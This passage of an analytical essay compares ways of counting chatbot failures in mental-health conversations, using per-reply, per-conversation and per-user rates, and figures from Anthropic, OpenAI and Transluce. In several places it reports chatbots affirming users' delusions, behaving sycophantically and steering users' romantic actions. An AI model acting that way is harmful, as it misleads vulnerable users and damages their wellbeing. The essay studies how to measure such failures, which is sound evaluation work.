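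The practical objections are harder to answer. Users may have several accounts or talk to several chatbots, and a developer can't observe a year of use before releasing a model. Developers could partly address this by simulating users who return for further chats, or by including some history from earlier chats in their tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on its difficult self-harm and violence conversations with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate chats.

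User ratings can't replace measured failure rates. Anthropic found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or advice. But they stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, so badly misled users may be especially unlikely to complain.

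### Three cases

The table counts failures in three kinds of harm, with the delusion shown both in one chat and spread over several.

| Case | Failing replies | Failing conversations | Affected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous dosage instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A delusion affirmed over fifty turns in one chat | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| The same fifty turns spread over five chats | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| A factual error corrected in the next reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |

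The dangerous dose and the corrected error produce the same failure counts, so no choice of unit can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the rubric has to grade how serious each failure is or record whether the chatbot corrected it.

The conversation is a good unit for the dangerous dose. The user may act on the instruction within minutes, so a correction may come too late, and a second dangerous answer in the same chat adds little harm. If such answers are rare and scattered, the choice of unit hardly affects the count, because 20 dangerous answers will usually mean 20 conversations and 20 people. The choice of denominator matters far more. If those 20 conversations are among a million, of which 2,000 include a question about doses, the failure rate is 0.002% of all conversations but 1% of those with such a question.

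Per-turn, per-conversation and per-user failure rates can all miss the harm of repeatedly affirming one user's delusion. Suppose chatbot A affirms one user's delusion fifty times in one conversation, while chatbot B affirms the delusions of fifty users once each and then starts to challenge them. If both have the same number of users, conversations and replies, their per-turn rates are equal, but B's per-conversation and per-user rates are fifty times as high as A's. Yet A's user may be far worse off than any of B's. Failure rates can't settle whether one severe harm is worse than fifty milder ones, because that is a value judgment. Reporting the average number of failures per failing conversation, 50 for A and 1 for B, would at least show this difference.

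The order of the replies also matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Two people scored how strongly the chatbot showed good and bad behaviors. The paper reports that conversations with nearly the same overall intensity developed very differently from turn to turn. A chatbot that affirms a delusion for ten turns and then challenges it for ten can have the same average score as one that does the reverse, but the second ends by affirming the delusion. If the user takes the delusion into new chats, only a per-user count shows that the failing conversations all belong to one person.

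The any-failure probability is the least suitable measure for a factual error that the chatbot later corrects, because it still counts the conversation as a failure. Judging only the end of the conversation is too lenient, because the user may already have copied the wrong fact into an email. Who noticed the error also matters, since a chatbot that corrects itself only when challenged leaves users who believed its first answer misinformed.

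A per-turn rate, with a separate count of uncorrected errors, describes this case best. An error should count as corrected only if the correction is explicit, which *TAF-MED* didn't require when it counted recoveries.

### Anthropic's figures

The disempowerment study covers about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 filtered out purely technical conversations, such as coding help, and rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Anthropic reports a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

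All these figures are per conversation. In one group of conversations in the study, each with 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait first. Each of these conversations counts once, the same as a conversation with a single exchange.

The rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations can't be converted to a per-turn rate without knowing how many replies were at fault. If conversations averaged five turns and each severe one contained a single bad reply, 0.015% of all replies would be bad. With fifty bad replies in each severe conversation, the rate would be 0.77%.

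Anthropic's figure of 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.077%) is not comparable to OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, even though the percentages are close. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, while OpenAI counted people by their own state, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

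Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may therefore miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying disempowerment at the user level. Its study rates whole conversations, so it can detect patterns across the exchanges within a conversation but not across separate conversations.

In its report on user well-being, Anthropic used different units for different tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. The table gives the share of inappropriate results for three models.

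| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Real conversations continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 22% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 14% | 9% |

The single-message figures count replies, the multi-turn figures count whole scenarios, and the two are judged by different criteria, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages, so those results alone give a buyer little reason to prefer either. But Sonnet's failure rate is 8 percentage points higher on the scenarios and 18 points higher on the continued conversations.

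Anthropic ran these tests without the instructions that Claude normally receives on Claude.ai. The results also don't reflect the banner that directs users to crisis services when a separate model detects a risk. The results therefore describe the underlying models rather than the product.

The report's sycophancy results are harder to interpret because Anthropic gives only relative scores. In long simulated conversations, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, but readers can't calculate from this how many replies or conversations failed.

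In another test, models continued older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10%. Some of the other 90% may have needed no correction, because Anthropic used a broad set of conversations without selecting those with inappropriate replies. Anthropic still sees significant room for improvement. It attributes the low score partly to training that made Opus 4.5 push back less than Haiku 4.5, which corrected course in 37%.

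### OpenAI's simulated users

OpenAI's system cards describe two ways of grading mental health conversations. The standard tests grade only the model's final reply. The tests with simulated users grade every reply the model gives, and the score is the share of those replies that comply with policy. This score doesn't measure how many conversations contained a failure.

The wording of the GPT-5.3 Instant card is ambiguous and could suggest an any-failure measure. The same wording appears in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card from September 2026, but all three still define the score as a share of assistant messages. The Astra card renames the score from "not_unsafe" to "safe" without changing that definition.

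The two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about the same update. The table shows self-harm results from the August card for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Final replies that failed | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies to simulated users that failed | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The failure rate on final replies barely changed, but the rate with simulated users tripled, an increase OpenAI calls a statistically significant regression. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The two tests use different conversations and grade different replies, so the table doesn't show that earlier replies got worse while final ones stayed the same.

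The scores are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the share of conversations with a failure. If each simulated conversation had ten turns, that share was between 3.3% and 33% for the June model and between 9.9% and 99% for its replacement. It could have risen up to thirtyfold, or fallen by more than two-thirds if the replacement's failures clustered in the same conversations much more than the June model's did. If failures were independent from turn to turn, the share would have risen from 29% to 65%.

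Readers also can't check which changes are significant, because the card doesn't give the number of conversations or replies behind each score. On emotional reliance, failures rose from 1.1% to 3.9% in the same update, a larger relative increase than on self-harm, but OpenAI doesn't list this as a significant regression. Fewer conversations or stronger clustering could explain why.

Scores with the same name aren't comparable across cards. GPT-5.3 Instant failed on 8.9% of self-harm replies in its own card, but on 18.4% in the August card. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and test data change over time, and that later cards may use updated versions of older models. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. Comparisons like this should use scores from the same card.

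The GPT-5.5 card also estimates that 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially break OpenAI's harassment policy. The estimate uses the method from Deployment Simulation, so it is also a rate per reply. It describes the model without the product's other safeguards, and OpenAI expects the real product's rate to be lower.

### Transluce and other outside tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research organization, published a much larger test with simulated users on August 31, 2026. The test included more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. Grader models scored each conversation for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots to help make the simulated users more realistic, although it designed many of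 them as difficult edge cases.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations (not replies), depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%.

The conversations contained more than a million messages, about 20 each, or roughly ten turns. If every conversation had exactly ten turns, a 36% failure rate per conversation would mean a per-turn rate between 3.6% and 36%, and a 2% rate per conversation would mean a per-turn rate between 0.2% and 2%. On OpenAI's mental health test, 1.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies failed. If those failures were independent, 17% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one, which is well within Transluce's range, even though 1.9% is lower than nearly all of Transluce's figures. The rubrics and simulated users also differ, so this shows only that the two sets of results needn't conflict.

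Transluce has released its transcripts, graders' results and rubrics. With these, anyone can grade the individual replies and calculate the per-turn rate, the hazards and the number of failures per failing conversation, which they couldn't do with only a published score.

Some tests produce scores that aren't failure rates in any unit. In MindEval, a test by the health company Sword Health, a grader reads the whole transcript and gives it 1 to 6 points on each of five criteria. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations, and each model gives four replies to each one. Experts assigned good and bad behaviors between −10 and 10 points. Because a model's 4,860 replies come from 1,215 conversations, the margin of error should account for clustering. Converting such scores to a failure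 rate requires a cut-off and the score of each reply or transcript, since the same average could come from uniformly mediocre answers or from a mix of excellent and dangerous ones.

The units behind the main published figures are as follows.

| Figure | What it counts | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,300, Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs | Each whole conversation |
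| 14%, Anthropic | Multi-turn scenarios that Opus 4.5 handled inappropriately | Each scenario |
| 9.9%, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol's replies that broke policy on self-harm | Every reply to a simulated user |
| 0.056%, OpenAI | GPT-5.5's replies that might break policy on harassment | One final reply per sampled conversation |
| 2% to 36%, Transluce | Conversations in which a new model reinforced delusions or mania | Each simulated conversation |
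| 0.38%, Stamatis and colleagues | Flagged conversations that received no crisis resources | Each real conversation |

### The numbers a reader needs

A tester doesn't have to choose one unit for every reader, because a short list of counts is enough to calculate the per-turn rate, the any-failure probability, the survival curve and the deployment rate. The list below is for a hypothetical test.

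| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversations and turns tested | 1,000 conversations, 5,000 turns |
| Failing conversations and failing turns | 40 conversations, 90 turns |
| First failures at each turn | 5, 5, 8, 10 and 12 at turns 1 to 5 |
| Test horizon | Five turns, continuing after a failure |
| Length weights | 55%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of real conversations last 1 to 5 turns, and 10% last longer |
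| Grader error on whole conversations | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% |

The per-turn failure rate is 90/5,000, or 1.8%, and the probability of at least one failure over five turns is 40/1,000, or 4.0%. Failing conversations contain 2.25 failures on average, so the failures cluster. The hazard rises from 0.5% at turn 1 to 12/972, or 1.2%, at turn 5, a change that isn't visible in either overall rate.

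The turns at which test conversations first failed also give the probability of at least one failure at every shorter length. That probability is 0.5% after one turn, 1.0% after two and 1.8% after three. Weighting these probabilities by how common each conversation length is in deployment gives a failure rate of 1.3%, if only the first five turns of longer conversations count. If all those longer conversations failed later, the rate would be 10.9%. Readers who know the test stopped at five turns can see that most of this uncertainty comes from the 10% of conversations that run longer.

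Correcting for the grader's mistakes lowers the any-failure probability from 4.0% to 3.4%. Correcting the per-turn rate would also require the grader's sensitivity and specificity on single replies. Each error rate should be reported with the number of human labels used to estimate it.

If conversations end at different turns, the tester should also report the number of conversations still at risk at each turn. In the example, readers can calculate this number from the first failures because every conversation ran to turn 5. A test that stops each conversation at its first failure can't count all failing turns, so it can't measure the per-turn rate for complete conversations or how often the chatbot recovers.

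These counts still don't show how many users were affected. A company would also have to report the number of users and each user's number of failing conversations. It could do this without releasing any transcripts, in a short table showing the share of users who had none, one, two to ten, or more than ten.

Each kind of harm should be counted separately. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000 in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of those 332, suicidal crisis for 4.5% and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. Even if a chatbot handled all three well, its failure rate on conversations about psychosis could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. An average over all 332 would not show this uncertainty.

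The test date and model version also belong with the counts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same developer interface to a ChatGPT model twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed.
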